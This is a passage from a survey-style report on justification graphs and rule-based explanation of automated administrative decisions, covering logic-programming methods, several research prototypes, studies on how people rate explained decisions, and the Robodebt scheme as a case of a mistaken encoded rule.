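Marynissen calls such a rule redundant because a shorter rule already covers the case, and shows that adding it changes no outcome. A graph that used the rule would contain all three facts, but it would also suggest that she needs to disprove only one of them. It's better to give her both graphs and tell her that either is sufficient.

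One of the two failed graphs for the allowance requires that she own no home and not be a student, and the other requires that she own no home and have a child. Each graph addresses both grounds for exclusion, so its false facts are a full list of what would have to be different for her to qualify by that route. A list taken from a single refusal graph would be incomplete.

Giving every graph isn't always practical, because the number of graphs can grow exponentially. Fandinno and Schulz show this with a chain of conclusions in which each step needs the previous one and either of two further facts. After n steps, there are 2ⁿ sets of facts that justify the last conclusion. If an applicant satisfies each of an allowance's ten conditions in two ways, there would be 1,024 graphs.

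Fandinno and Schulz mention a compact alternative, a formula that lists the two options at each step instead of every combination. They object that it isn't minimal and so isn't as concise as they want. For someone reading a letter this seems a weak objection, since ten lines with two options each are much easier to use than 1,024 separate lists. The problem is also less serious for refusals under a statute with this structure. Failing any one of the ten conditions is enough for a refusal, and failing a condition means satisfying neither of its options, so there are at most ten graphs, and an authority could list them all.

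### Circular rules

Statutes sometimes make one person's entitlement depend on another's. Suppose Anna qualifies for a supplement only if her partner Ben does, and Ben qualifies only if Anna does:

```
anna ← ben
ben  ← anna
```

The only graph for Anna's claim loops endlessly between her and Ben. It has no last fact to evaluate, so the result depends entirely on the branch evaluation.

The Kripke-Kleene evaluation makes every infinite branch unknown, so both claims remain unknown. Unlike in the case of the unanswered question about children, these graphs contain no open fact, so the authority could not settle the matter by asking Anna and Ben more questions.

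Under the well-founded evaluation, an infinite branch is false if from some point on it contains only positive facts, true if from some point on it contains only negative ones, and unknown if it keeps switching between the two. Anna's and Ben's claims both go round a circle of positive facts, so both are false. Both refusals are true because their branches run forever through the negative facts ∼anna and ∼ben. The principle is that a claim can't support itself. If Anna also had an independent ground, such as a disability, her claim would have a finite graph, and Ben's could rest on hers.

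If the authority's letter told Anna, "You do not qualify because Ben does not, and Ben does not because you do not," it would describe the graph accurately, but she would probably think it was a mistake. The authority would do better to explain that neither partner has a ground for qualifying that does not depend on the other partner qualifying.

Marynissen also describes the opposite convention, the co-well-founded evaluation, under which a circle of positive facts is true. Anna and Ben would then both get the supplement. The legislature might have intended this if it wanted to reserve the supplement for couples who apply together, in which case the well-founded evaluation would refuse exactly the people the provision was meant for. The written rules are the same either way, so choosing a branch evaluation can amount to interpreting the statute, and a programmer may make that choice simply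 by picking a tool.

Circles that include a negation raise a different problem. Imagine that a person may receive a heating supplement only if she doesn't receive a travel supplement, and the reverse:

```
heating ← ∼travel
travel  ← ∼heating
```

The branches switch endlessly between positive and negative facts, so the well-founded evaluation makes both supplements unknown. The stable evaluation, which corresponds to the usual meaning of answer set programs, gives each branch the value of the first fact whose sign differs from that of the starting fact, so "heating" has the same value as ∼travel. Two definite outcomes fit the rules, one with the heating supplement and one with the travel supplement. If the authority pays for heating, the graph for refusing travel leads to the heating payment, and the evaluation ignores the rest of the branch. The graph gives no reason for preferring heating.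 Someone chose between two lawful outcomes, and the reason for that choice has to come from outside the rules.

This ambiguity can't occur under the Kripke-Kleene and well-founded evaluations. Marynissen shows that if the rules for facts and their negations are suitably matched and the open facts are fixed, exactly one assignment of values fits. This is desirable for a bound decision.

### Consistency

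A set of graphs would be worthless as legal justification if it supported the allowance and its refusal at the same time. Marynissen calls a system consistent if

```
SV(∼x, I) = ∼SV(x, I)
```

for every defined fact x and every assignment I. When the refusal is true, the allowance must be false, and when one is unknown, so is the other.

Careless rules can easily justify both a decision and its opposite. Suppose the statute has a separate section on late applications, and the encoder adds the rule ∼grant ← late without changing the rule for "grant". Someone who meets all the conditions but applies late then has one true graph for the allowance and another for the refusal. Marynissen therefore requires the rules for a fact and its negation to be complementary, as the derived rules for the housing allowance are. The encoder should have added ∼late to the conditions for the allowance and derived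 the ground for refusal by complementation.

With complementary rules, a fact and its negation can never both be true. Any rule for a fact and any rule for its negation contain at least one pair of opposite conditions. Following these pairs down a graph for each fact gives a branch of one graph whose exact negation is a branch of the other. For example, an allowance graph that relies on the applicant having a child contains the branch "grant", "∼excluded", "hasChild", and the refusal graph contains the branch "∼grant", "excluded", "∼hasChild". If every branch of the allowance graph is true, the refusal graph must contain a false branch, so the minimum over its branches is false. The argument applies to any pair of such graphs, provided that negating a branch also negates the fact the evaluation assigns to it.

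Consistency also requires that if no graph gives the refusal a value above false, some graph makes the allowance true. This is harder to prove and depends on the branch evaluation. Marynissen proves it for the Kripke-Kleene, well-founded and stable evaluations, for the mirror images of the last two, and for the supported evaluation, which looks only one step down from the conclusion. Under these evaluations, letting a justification explain the same fact by different rules in different places never yields a better value and often yields an infinite structure, so software can safely keep to graphs that use one rule per fact.

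Some evaluations are not consistent. Marynissen constructs one that distinguishes between infinite branches that always make the same choice at the same fact and branches that vary their choices. With only four circular rules, it can make a fact false while the fact's negation is only unknown. Anyone who invents a new convention for evaluating legal rules, say for a special kind of circular entitlement, would therefore have to prove consistency again. For finite sets of rules, Marynissen derives general conditions that guarantee consistency by treating each graph as a strategy in a game between a player who wants the fact to be true and an opponent who wants it to be false.

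The housing allowance rules contain no circles, so every branch ends in an open fact and the more difficult proofs aren't needed. But rules can be consistent and still misread the statute, for example by wrongly excluding all students.

### Explaining why something is absent

Justification theory treats ∼x in the same way as x, so it can explain a refusal in the same way as a grant. Many other methods for explaining rule-based programs belong to answer set programming, where a solution is a set of true facts and anything not in the set counts as false. A refusal of the allowance is then the absence of "grant" from the set. Some of these methods explain that absence, while others only assume it.

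Fandinno and Schulz give a medical example in which a program recommends an implanted lens to Peter, a shortsighted patient. An explanation that included only the facts in favour would be that Peter is shortsighted, but this supports glasses, contact lenses and laser surgery equally well. The program chose the implanted lens because it had ruled out the others. It ruled out glasses because Peter plays sports, contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and laser surgery because he is a student without rich parents.

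Enrico Pontelli and colleagues developed off-line justifications, which are graphs that mark each fact as true or false. These graphs explain a false fact by giving a smallest set of conditions whose failure defeats every rule for it, much as complementation does. The refused student would get essentially the same graph as before, with an added arrow from the absent child to a symbol meaning that no rule or entry establishes a child. The method leaves a few absences as assumptions when they come from circles with negations. With the two supplements, for example, it may assume that the person doesn't receive the travel supplement without explaining why.

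LABAS justifications, which build on argumentation theory, go further and show the circle openly. They explain the missing travel supplement by the heating supplement and the heating supplement by the missing travel supplement. For the housing allowance, they start from the argument that a resident on a low income qualifies if no exclusion applies. A second argument, that she is a childless student and therefore excluded, attacks the first. LABAS justifications omit intermediate steps, which keeps them short but can hide some of the links between the statute and the facts.

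These justifications have an advantage when there are several grounds, because the explanation of a false conclusion includes every successful attack on it. The student who also owns a home would see both reasons. A serious limitation is that the method can explain a failure only if there is an argument for the conclusion, and an argument can't start from a fact that nobody has established. If an applicant isn't a resident, there is no argument for the allowance and so no attack on it, and the explanation is empty. The method would thus explain refusals based on exclusions but not those based on an unmet basic condition.

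Causal graphs, in their original form, take all absences as given and don't explain them. A false fact has no cause, so a refusal represented only as a false fact would have no graph. The encoder could instead make "refused" a fact and add a rule that derives it from "excluded". The graph would then lead from "student" through "excluded" to "refused". It would still omit the fact that the student has no child, although having one would have changed the result.

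There is a reasonable argument for leaving out exceptions that didn't apply. Fandinno and Schulz discuss a shooting in which the victim dies from a bullet wound. It would be strange to list among the causes that the gunpowder wasn't wet and that the victim wore no bulletproof vest, and the list of such exceptions might never end. Similarly, a letter awarding the allowance doesn't need to mention every exclusion that didn't apply. But someone who is refused needs to know which missing fact would have helped her. A later extension of causal graphs deals with this by recording what prevented a conclusion. For the student, it would show that her residence and low income would have led to the allowance had she not been a student.

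Another method in the survey, why-not provenance, lists changes to the program that would produce a different result. For the refused student, one of these is to add the fact that she has a child, which is useful to know. The list would also include deleting the rule about students, which only a legislature could do, and adding the allowance itself as a fact, which assumes what she is trying to obtain. Somebody would have to remove changes like these two.

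The system s(CASP) instead works backwards from a question, such as why there is no allowance. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system turns a successful search for an answer into a proof tree. To answer questions about absences, s(CASP) automatically generates "dual" rules, which resemble the rules that complementation produces. The tree for the refused student would include her exclusion, her student status and the absence of a child.

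The s(CASP) system can also answer with a condition instead of a list of cases. In a small test program, Bob either goes to the opera or stays at home, and he stays at home on Monday. When asked when Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) returned a single answer, any day except Monday. The standard solver clingo produced 64 solutions for an equivalent program, and an explanation tool built on causal graphs took ten times as long as s(CASP) to justify the results. An applicant could perhaps learn which range of incomes would qualify her in the same way.

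Arias and colleagues argue that s(CASP) strikes a balance, because it explains only those absences that the answer depends on and avoids redundant explanations. It does the latter by making the dual rules exclude one another. For the housing allowance, they would look roughly like this:

```
not grant if not resident
not grant if resident and not lowIncome
not grant if resident, lowIncome and excluded
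```

An applicant who lives outside the town and earns too much can be refused only under the residence rule, because the income rule applies only to residents. Her income will never appear in the tree, and if she moves to the town and applies again, she will be refused again. The student who also owns a home is better off, because both of her grounds are ordinary rules for "excluded", and s(CASP) can produce a separate tree for each if the user asks for further answers. Whether a second ground can be shown thus depends on whether the statute's encoder wrote it as a condition or as an exclusion, which should make no difference to the person refused. Arias and colleagues note that the system could generate all the explanations with more computing time and suggest making this an option, but it ought to be the default for refusals.

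Even a method that explains every absence may rely on a blank field in a form. An ordinary answer set program treats a fact as false if no rule or entry supports it. If the applicant skipped the question about children, the program would conclude that she has none, apply the exclusion and produce a formally valid tree for the refusal. Justification theory avoids this by allowing an open fact to be unknown. In s(CASP), the encoder can use a stricter kind of negation, which requires explicit evidence that something is false. The exclusion would then apply only if the file showed that the applicant had no child. The authority would still need a rule that stops it from treating her as eligible before she has answered.

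## Turning graphs into explanations people can use

In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London began turning British statutes into programs that could show how they reached a conclusion. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, encoded much of the 1981 Act in Prolog, a language in which programs are written as logical rules. A user who learned that Peter was a British citizen could type "how" to see the rule and its conditions, then "how 2" to see what supported the second condition. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues (1987), in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, then encoded the law on Supplementary Benefit, a payment for people who could not meet their needs. Two people new to the work, with no expert legal help, wrote about 450 clauses in two months and covered roughly 90% of the relevant legislation. Neither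 team intended its program to be used for real decisions.

### A prototype for Belgian notaries

Property buyers in Belgium pay a registration duty. The rate depends on the region and on whether the purchase qualifies for a discount, for instance because the house is "modest". In *Legislation in the knowledge base paradigm*, Deryck, Devriendt and colleagues (2019) describe a prototype they developed with a notary, Luc Van Pelt, who wanted support during client interviews that wouldn't disturb the conversation. The prototype runs on a reasoning system called IDP, which keeps the encoded law separate from the procedures that use it. It can therefore use the same encoding to calculate the duty, explain it or determine what to ask next.

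The first version encoded 11 articles of law as 53 concepts, 6 constraints and 14 rules. This took about 10 person-days, much of it spent choosing the concepts. Then a Flemish decree of May 2018 changed the criterion for a modest house from a theoretical rental value to the actual selling price. The team updated the encoding in half a person-day. They removed 16 concepts and added 18, changed or deleted 11 of the 20 rules and constraints, and wrote 4 new constraints.

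Deryck and colleagues conclude that such an encoding is easy to maintain. This matters for the duty to give reasons because a letter that explains outdated law doesn't help the person who receives it. But they measured only one reform, and the people who made the update already knew the encoding. They also don't report comparing the program's results with notaries' own calculations, so the half-day figure measures the effort of the update but not its accuracy.

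After trying the first version, the notary's office asked for conclusions that clients could check and for the program to stop prompting notaries to ask irrelevant questions. The team added a function for each request.

The explanation function starts from a distinction between what the notary entered and what the program inferred. Each inferred statement has a question mark beside it. When the notary clicks on it, the program looks for a small part of her input that is enough to produce the inference. If T is the encoded law, C is everything she entered and a is the inferred statement, the task is:

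```
find a minimal set E ⊆ C such that T and E together force a
```

"Minimal" means that if she withdrew any entry in E, the remaining ones would no longer force a. A client surprised by the rate can therefore see which answers led to it, and the notary can change one immediately.

The relevance function determines which questions still matter. Under one encoded rule, a purchase counts as a "social" registration if the seller is licensed and the buyer will use the property for social habitation. Once the notary has entered a different purpose, the seller's licence can't affect the result. To detect this, the program builds a graph of which statements depend on which others, starting from the registration type. A question is relevant if its answer is still open and a path connects it to the registration type without passing through a statement that the known facts settle. The buyer's purpose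 makes the combined condition false, which blocks the only path to the licence. The program then turns the buttons for the licence question grey, though the notary can still answer it.

Deryck and colleagues base the relevance function on justification theory, though their paper describes both in a highly simplified form. The explanation function only tests which inputs are enough to force a conclusion, without using the theory, and this affects what its explanations can contain.

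### Facts without the steps between them

A minimal set of inputs lists the facts but omits the legal steps between them and the conclusion. In a simplified example from the Belgian work, the rate is 1% for a social registration, 7% for a modest house and 10% otherwise. To explain a 1% rate, the function would return the seller's licence and the buyer's purpose. Its output would not include the fact that these make the registration social, or that social registrations have their own rate.

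Most people who receive a decision can't supply the missing step from memory, as a notary can. The student who was refused a housing allowance in the earlier example would learn only that she is a student and has no child. She would not learn that the statute excludes childless students, or which provision does so. If she also owned a home, there would be two minimal sets, but the function as described would return only one.

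The method is also risky as a source of legal reasons because it can infer facts from conclusions as well as conclusions from facts. Suppose the notary enters the 1% rate because her client hopes to pay it. That rate requires a social registration, which requires a licensed seller, so the program infers that the seller is licensed. If she asks why, the minimal set is the rate she entered. The inference is valid and helps someone planning a purchase, but the wish to pay 1% is not evidence that the seller has a licence. A justification graph avoids this problem because its arrows lead only from a conclusion to the facts from which a rule derives it. An authority that wanted to use minimal sets in its letters would have to limit them to conclusions that follow from facts under a legal rule.

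### Tax interest in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration keeps the legal steps in some of its decision software, which it builds with a tool called ALEF (Agile Law Execution Factory). Specialists write the rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted language that lawyers can read and a computer can execute. For example, a rule might require the administration to charge interest on any tax not paid by the due date. In *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023) say that tools like ALEF could help to explain decisions but often lack an adequate way to do so, so they built one.

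Their program imports everything in the ALEF models, including the rules, the objects the rules are about, and the messages that carry data in and out. It reduces this to a simpler graph and stores it in Neo4j, a graph database. To explain a decision, it fills in the taxpayer's values. Both the rules and the variables they use are nodes in this graph, so the person who writes a rule can attach its legal source to it, and the source appears in the explanation.

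Users get explanations by asking predefined questions. Zuurmond and colleagues adapted the question types from research on what users of AI systems want to know. Five types concern an individual decision, and a justification graph could in principle supply the answer to each.

| Question | What the answer gives | What it requires of a justification graph |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The decision and the input used | The conclusion and the open facts |
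| Why? | The reasoning from the input to the decision | A true graph for the decision |
| Why not? | Why a different decision did not result | The false facts in every graph for the other decision |
| What if? | The decision after a change in the input | The same calculation with one open fact changed |
| How to? | How to reach a desired decision when some input is still missing | Values for the unknown facts that would make one graph true |

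Other types concern the system as a whole, such as which inputs it could use and whether it meets a given requirement.

The team tried the method on software that calculates tax interest. They had two groups of users in mind, neither of them taxpayers. The first group is the model experts who write and check the rules. An expert can ask whether the program can produce all its outputs. If it cannot, a table and a diagram show what is missing, such as a rule that leads to the start and end dates of the interest period. The expert can then fix the gap before anyone receives a decision.

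The second group is the legal support staff who deal with taxpayers' questions. When a taxpayer asks why she has to pay interest, the staff member sees the rule that applied and a link to the law. The screen also lists the conditions that were met, such as an overdue payment, with a diagram connecting them to the result. A longer version traces the reasoning back through earlier rules. The explanation covers the legal ground, the facts and the link between them, but the taxpayer receives only the staff member's interpretation of it.

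The case study demonstrates answers to "what" and "why" questions for support staff. A taxpayer who wants to dispute the interest would often need answers to "why not" or "how to" questions instead, which are harder to produce because they have to cover every way to reach the other result. Zuurmond and colleagues also don't measure whether the tool helps staff explain decisions more accurately.

Bench-Capon and colleagues recognised in 1987 that one explanation would not suit everyone. Supplementary Benefit law relaxed a condition for people who cared for someone "severely disabled". The official handbook largely reduced the test for severe disability to whether the disabled person was entitled to a particular other benefit. A clerk could check that in the person's records, but an adviser helping a claimant might have no access to them. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore wanted a neutral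 encoding of the law with a separate layer for each kind of user, though they were unsure whether a common core would work in practice. The Dutch database similarly shows different parts of one graph to different people. A letter to the taxpayer would need its own layer.

### Rules without the facts

A more recent system, from Toulouse, justifies its conclusions with rules. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is meant to help police forces check whether they may process or share personal data. Its main legal source is the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police work. The program suggests an answer, and a human makes the decision.

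Their example is Article 10 of the directive. It allows the police to process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only if this is strictly necessary and there are appropriate safeguards. At least one of three grounds must also apply: a law authorises the processing, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. The team encodes each such rule as two database queries. One tests whether the rule applies to the situation, and the other tests whether the situation meets the rule's conditions. They also label each rule as permitting, prohibiting or requiring an action, or as leaving people free not to take it.

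After removing rules that an exception overrides, the program has a list of applicable rules and a list of satisfied ones. The algorithm that generates the justification works through them as follows:

1. If no rule applies, it reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations.
2. If some rules apply but the situation satisfies none of them, the case is undecided and the program asks for more information.
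3. If the satisfied rules are compatible, it returns their joint conclusion, with the list of rules as the justification. A permission and an obligation together give an obligation, for example.
4. If the satisfied rules conflict, it returns the contradiction and the rules responsible. The user says which should prevail, and an expert later reviews that choice.

This is the reverse of the Belgian function, which returns facts without rules. An officer learns that Article 10 permits the processing, but the list is the same whether a law authorised it or the suspect had published the data. If the suspect later complained, the officer would need to know which of these grounds applied.

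The program gives more detail when a case is undecided. It turns each applicable rule into a decision tree that tests one condition after another. The simplest version stops at the first failure, so an officer might confirm that the processing is necessary, run the program again and only then discover that none of the three grounds applies. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues avoid this by having the program record the failed condition, remove it and anything that depends on it from the rule, and continue testing, so that it can prompt the officer for everything at once. The same procedure would let a refused applicant see all the unmet conditions before deciding whether to apply again.

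However, the program uses the trees only if the situation satisfies no rule at all, and this causes a problem with defaults. The team also encodes the assumption behind Article 10, that processing sensitive data is prohibited unless the article permits it. Suppose an officer forgets to enter that the processing is necessary. The permission fails and the default prohibition remains, so the case counts as decided under the published algorithm. The officer gets a prohibition justified by the default, and the program never searches for the missing entry. Treating a prohibition that rests only on a default as undecided would solve this.

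Bouche-Pillon and colleagues still extract the rules by hand and have tested the system only as a proof of concept. They plan larger experiments with real data.

### How people respond to reasons

The Belgian team had feedback from one notary's office. None of these projects measured how people respond to explanations of decisions that affect them. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in which people read about fictional decisions.

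Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran the most informative study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read about decisions on three requests: an asylum seeker's to move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother's for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's for a place on a master's programme in psychology. Half the participants saw decisions with an official's signature, while the other half read that the decision was fully automated.

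Participants also saw one of five kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, some letters gave only the refusal. Others added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", which does not explain the refusal. A third version stated the criteria for allocating places, and the last two also applied them to the mother. One of these gave the cause, that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places. The other gave a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

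Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to this average, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
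| Criteria only | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Applying the criteria to the individual made the largest difference, especially for automated decisions. When decisions came without reasons, participants rated automated ones almost 0.6 points lower than human ones. With either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. This is encouraging for justification graphs, since they are best at connecting a general rule to the facts of one case. The causal letter is close to what a graph would produce, although in the daycare case it cited no provision and so would not fully state the legal ground.

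Overall, people's ratings of causal and counterfactual reasons did not differ statistically significantly, except in the daycare case, where people preferred the causal reason. Perhaps a mother who wanted daycare within walking distance disliked being told that she should have looked further away, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The results for the university case are a reason to be wary of long explanations. When a human had made the decision, the empty reference to regulations did about as well as the individual reasons and better than the criteria alone. The criteria were much longer in this case than in the other two. Henning and Langenbach suspect that readers had too much information, though they can't separate the effect of length from that of other differences between the cases. A full printout of a justification graph could easily be even longer.

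Perceived fairness is a poor test of legal adequacy. The sentence "we followed the applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although no court would accept it as reasons for a refusal. An authority that chose its letters by such ratings might be tempted to give no further explanation.

Dutch research on the police points in a similar direction. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021) reports two experiments with a police system in which giving any explanation greatly increased citizens' trust, while the type of explanation made little difference. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added advice on what else the citizen could do, which had a small but real effect. The later journal article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), suggests that people may be responding to the visible effort to explain, whatever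 the explanation contains. That fits the German study's result for the empty sentence, but not the large advantage it found for individual reasons. The Dutch research measured trust in a recommendation and the German study measured the fairness of a decision, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared explaining an algorithm with making it accessible to outsiders, using a denied visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, and FORRT's replication database entry for it records a mixed result. They confirmed that explanations increase trust but, unlike the original study, found that access mattered too.

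A University of Amsterdam study, *Governmental transparency in the era of artificial intelligence* (2019), developed a framework for assessing the quality of public authorities' explanations of legal decisions. It concluded that authorities could communicate better by making explanations more interactive. Citizens could select the parts of a decision that interest them and see the calculations and sources of law behind each one. The nationality program offered something like this in 1986 with its "how" command. Interactive explanations might also ease the problem of length, since a reader could open only the branch she wants to dispute.

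### What nobody has tested

Nobody seems to have given people a letter generated from a justification graph and checked whether they could use it. The experiments measure trust and perceived fairness, mostly among people with nothing at stake. Henning and Langenbach also asked how understandable the decisions were, but someone can find a letter clear and still miss a mistake in it. They used cases with simple criteria that led directly to the outcome, and they leave open how reasons would work for complex or discretionary decisions.

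The purpose of giving reasons suggests a more demanding test. Researchers could send participants refusals based on a fictional file, some with a wrong fact or a misapplied rule, and ask them whether to appeal and on what ground. One group would get the minimal set of facts, another the list of rules, and a third the full chain from rule to fact. Some refusals should rest on two grounds, each sufficient on its own, to test whether participants realise that disproving only one won't change the outcome. If the third group did no better at spotting the errors, the extra steps in a graph would do little for the person refused, though they might still be useful to a court.

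## What a correct graph can leave unjustified

A justification graph can prove that a refusal follows from the encoded rules and the facts in the file, but still leave the refused person's objections unanswered. She may object that the rules misstate the law, that the facts are wrong, that the authority had a choice and never explained it, or that its criteria are unreasonable.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services relied on a mistaken rule to claim money back from people who had received social security benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme, known as Robodebt, worked. For each fortnight in which someone had received a benefit, the system compared the employment income she had reported with her annual income, according to the tax office, divided by the number of fortnights in the year.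 If the averaged figure was higher, the department inferred that she had under-reported her income and invited her to prove otherwise. If she didn't, it demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job. She received benefits from January to June and correctly reported that she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so she appears to have concealed $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. In the notation of justification graphs, the scheme's reasoning for one fortnight was roughly this:

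```
underReported ← onBenefit, averageAboveReported
debt          ← underReported, ∼rebutted
```

If she no longer has her payslips, all the open facts in the graph for "debt" are true. The rules then derive that she under-reported her income and has a debt, although she reported correctly and owes nothing. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so old payslips would often have been hard to find.

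The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act 1991. Many recipients' earnings varied widely from fortnight to fortnight. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A government statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000.

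In defence of graphs, writing the rule down makes this mistake easy to see. Anyone with irregular earnings would notice that the debt depends on an average. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but he told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*) that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". A published rule would have shown whether they had. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that authorities make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Australia's new duty to mention automated decisions in privacy policies does not require this.

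Disclosure only helps if someone with the power to stop the scheme acts on it. The Department of Social Services had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the 2015 proposal was being prepared, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. In late 2019 the Federal Court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

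If every debt notice had included a graph, people could have made that argument years earlier. They would still have needed to know what the Act says, so the graph would have to cite the provision behind each rule. An honest encoder who looked for a provision that allowed averaging might also have noticed that there was none.

### Writing the law itself as rules

Encoding errors can occur because someone has to translate the law after the legislature passes it. The legislature could instead enact a formal text. Guintchev and colleagues compare the two approaches using the EU rule on lorry drivers' hours, which they translated into a formal language.

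The regulation limits driving to nine hours a day, or ten on up to two days a week. It defines "daily driving time" as the driving between two rest periods, so one driving period can start on Sunday evening and end on Monday. The text doesn't specify which week that period belongs to. Suppose a driver has used both extensions by Saturday and then drives ten hours overnight from Sunday to Monday. The drive is illegal if it counts towards the first week, but legal if it counts towards the second and the driver uses no more than one other extension that week. The programmer has to choose which week to count it in, and a driver who is fined may never learn about that choice.

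A formal text would have to settle this, but it can contain its own mistakes. Guintchev and colleagues note that minutes would suit the regulation better, but they count time in whole hours to keep their example simple. A drive of nine and a half hours would therefore need rounding, and rounding down would hide an extension. Their rule also has the form "if this list is a valid weekly record, then the limits hold", which in logic is true whenever the first part is false. A corrupted record would therefore count as compliant unless another part of the program rejected it first.

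The main technical advantage of a formal text is that engineers can prove mathematically that a program follows it. A proof assistant, a small and heavily tested program, checks each step of the proof. But, as Guintchev and colleagues stress, no proof can establish that the formal text matches what the legislature meant. Robodebt's software could have passed this kind of proof check with the averaging rule intact.

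They organise their comparison around five legal principles. The table gives their main findings.

| Principle | Law in ordinary language | Law in a formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act under the law | Fits existing legislative practice, but software is more prone to error | Allows proof that the software matches the text, but fits poorly with current institutions |
| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their actions | Familiar to citizens, but open to several readings | Has one meaning, which most citizens can't read |
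| No arbitrary decisions | Programmers pick a reading without giving reasons for it | The same input always gives the same result |
| Reasons for decisions | Officials can write reasons from the text, but these may not match the software | Running the program gives no reasons, though a proof of correctness partly makes up for this |
| Clarity | Easy to read, although the software may remain opaque | Unintelligible to most people, and the data behind a decision may be hard to retrieve |

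The finding on arbitrariness overstates what formal languages achieve. Robodebt applied one formula to everybody, yet its demands lacked a sufficient basis. Guintchev and colleagues' own definition of an arbitrary decision includes decisions that lack such a basis, so treating everybody identically satisfies only part of the principle against arbitrariness.

Justification graphs are better at giving reasons than the table suggests. A graph built from the rules that the program ran gives the grounds for the decision in one person's case. This addresses Guintchev and colleagues' objection that a description of how software works doesn't explain why it reached a particular decision. Unlike the reasons in an official's letter, these grounds can't diverge from the software. The remaining problem is to put the graph into words. Guintchev and colleagues leave open whether structured forms of ordinary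 language might combine the advantages of both approaches. The Dutch tax administration's RegelSpraak is an attempt at this.

### Why the authority believed the facts

Suppose an authority refuses a housing allowance because the applicant's income is above the limit. If income is an open fact, the graph stops there. The applicant can't tell from it whether the figure came from payslips or from the tax office, or why the authority preferred it to the figure she gave.

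Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) list what Spanish judges can review even when an authority has discretion, including the "determining facts", such as whether a family really lived near the school it applied to. Their program, s(LAW), builds on s(CASP), the system that works backwards from a question, and it distinguishes between evidence for a fact, evidence against it and no information. If an official doubts that a document is valid, she can leave the fact open, and the program evaluates both possibilities.

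One fictional pupil, student 4, has a sibling at the school. Nobody has recorded whether her family receives a minimum-income benefit or whether she has an English certificate. The program can justify giving her a place by assuming both the benefit and the certificate, and it can justify refusing her by assuming there is no benefit. The official can see that the benefit matters and ask for proof of it. If the family then produces a doubtful letter, the program can't determine whether the official should believe it.

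The graph can at least go one level deeper. An encoder can turn the income from an open fact into a defined one:

```
incomeAboveLimit ← taxRecordAboveLimit, ∼payslipsShowLess
```

An authority that wants to rely on the tax record must then deal with the payslips. It might add rules for which documents it accepts and which prevails when two conflict. Robodebt's flaw was also partly about evidence, since an accurate annual income figure could still be poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

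The law sometimes specifies which record counts. The drivers' regulation defines driving time as the driving that the tachograph, a recording device in the vehicle, has registered or that someone has entered by hand. A graph that ends at the tachograph record therefore traces driving time back as far as the legal definition does. But Guintchev and colleagues point out that the data may be so bulky and awkwardly formatted that nobody could check them before the legal deadline.

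Any chain of evidence has to end somewhere, and the duty to give reasons doesn't require an authority to trace every fact back to its origin. It would usually be enough to store the source and date of each open fact and the name of the official who accepted it. If the evidence conflicted, that official should also explain in words why she preferred one document or witness. The same applies if a learned model supplied the fact, though the official may be less able to explain why it is credible.

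### School places in Madrid

Rules are harder to encode when they contain open-textured terms or leave the authority a choice. Admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region involves both. When a school has more applicants than places, applicants receive points. Priority criteria include a sibling at the school, a home or workplace nearby and a minimum-income benefit. Complementary criteria include a large or single-parent family, a disability, parents who work at the school or once attended it, and being a victim of gender violence or terrorism. Each school may also award a few points for "other circumstances" that it chooses.

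Arias and colleagues simplified this considerably. In their encoding, a pupil may get a place if she meets one requirement from each of two groups and no exception applies. The first group covers large families, minimum-income benefits and disability in the family. The second covers siblings at the school, a parent or guardian who works there, relatives who once attended, and proximity to the school. The exception applies to pupils from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section but lack the required English certificate.

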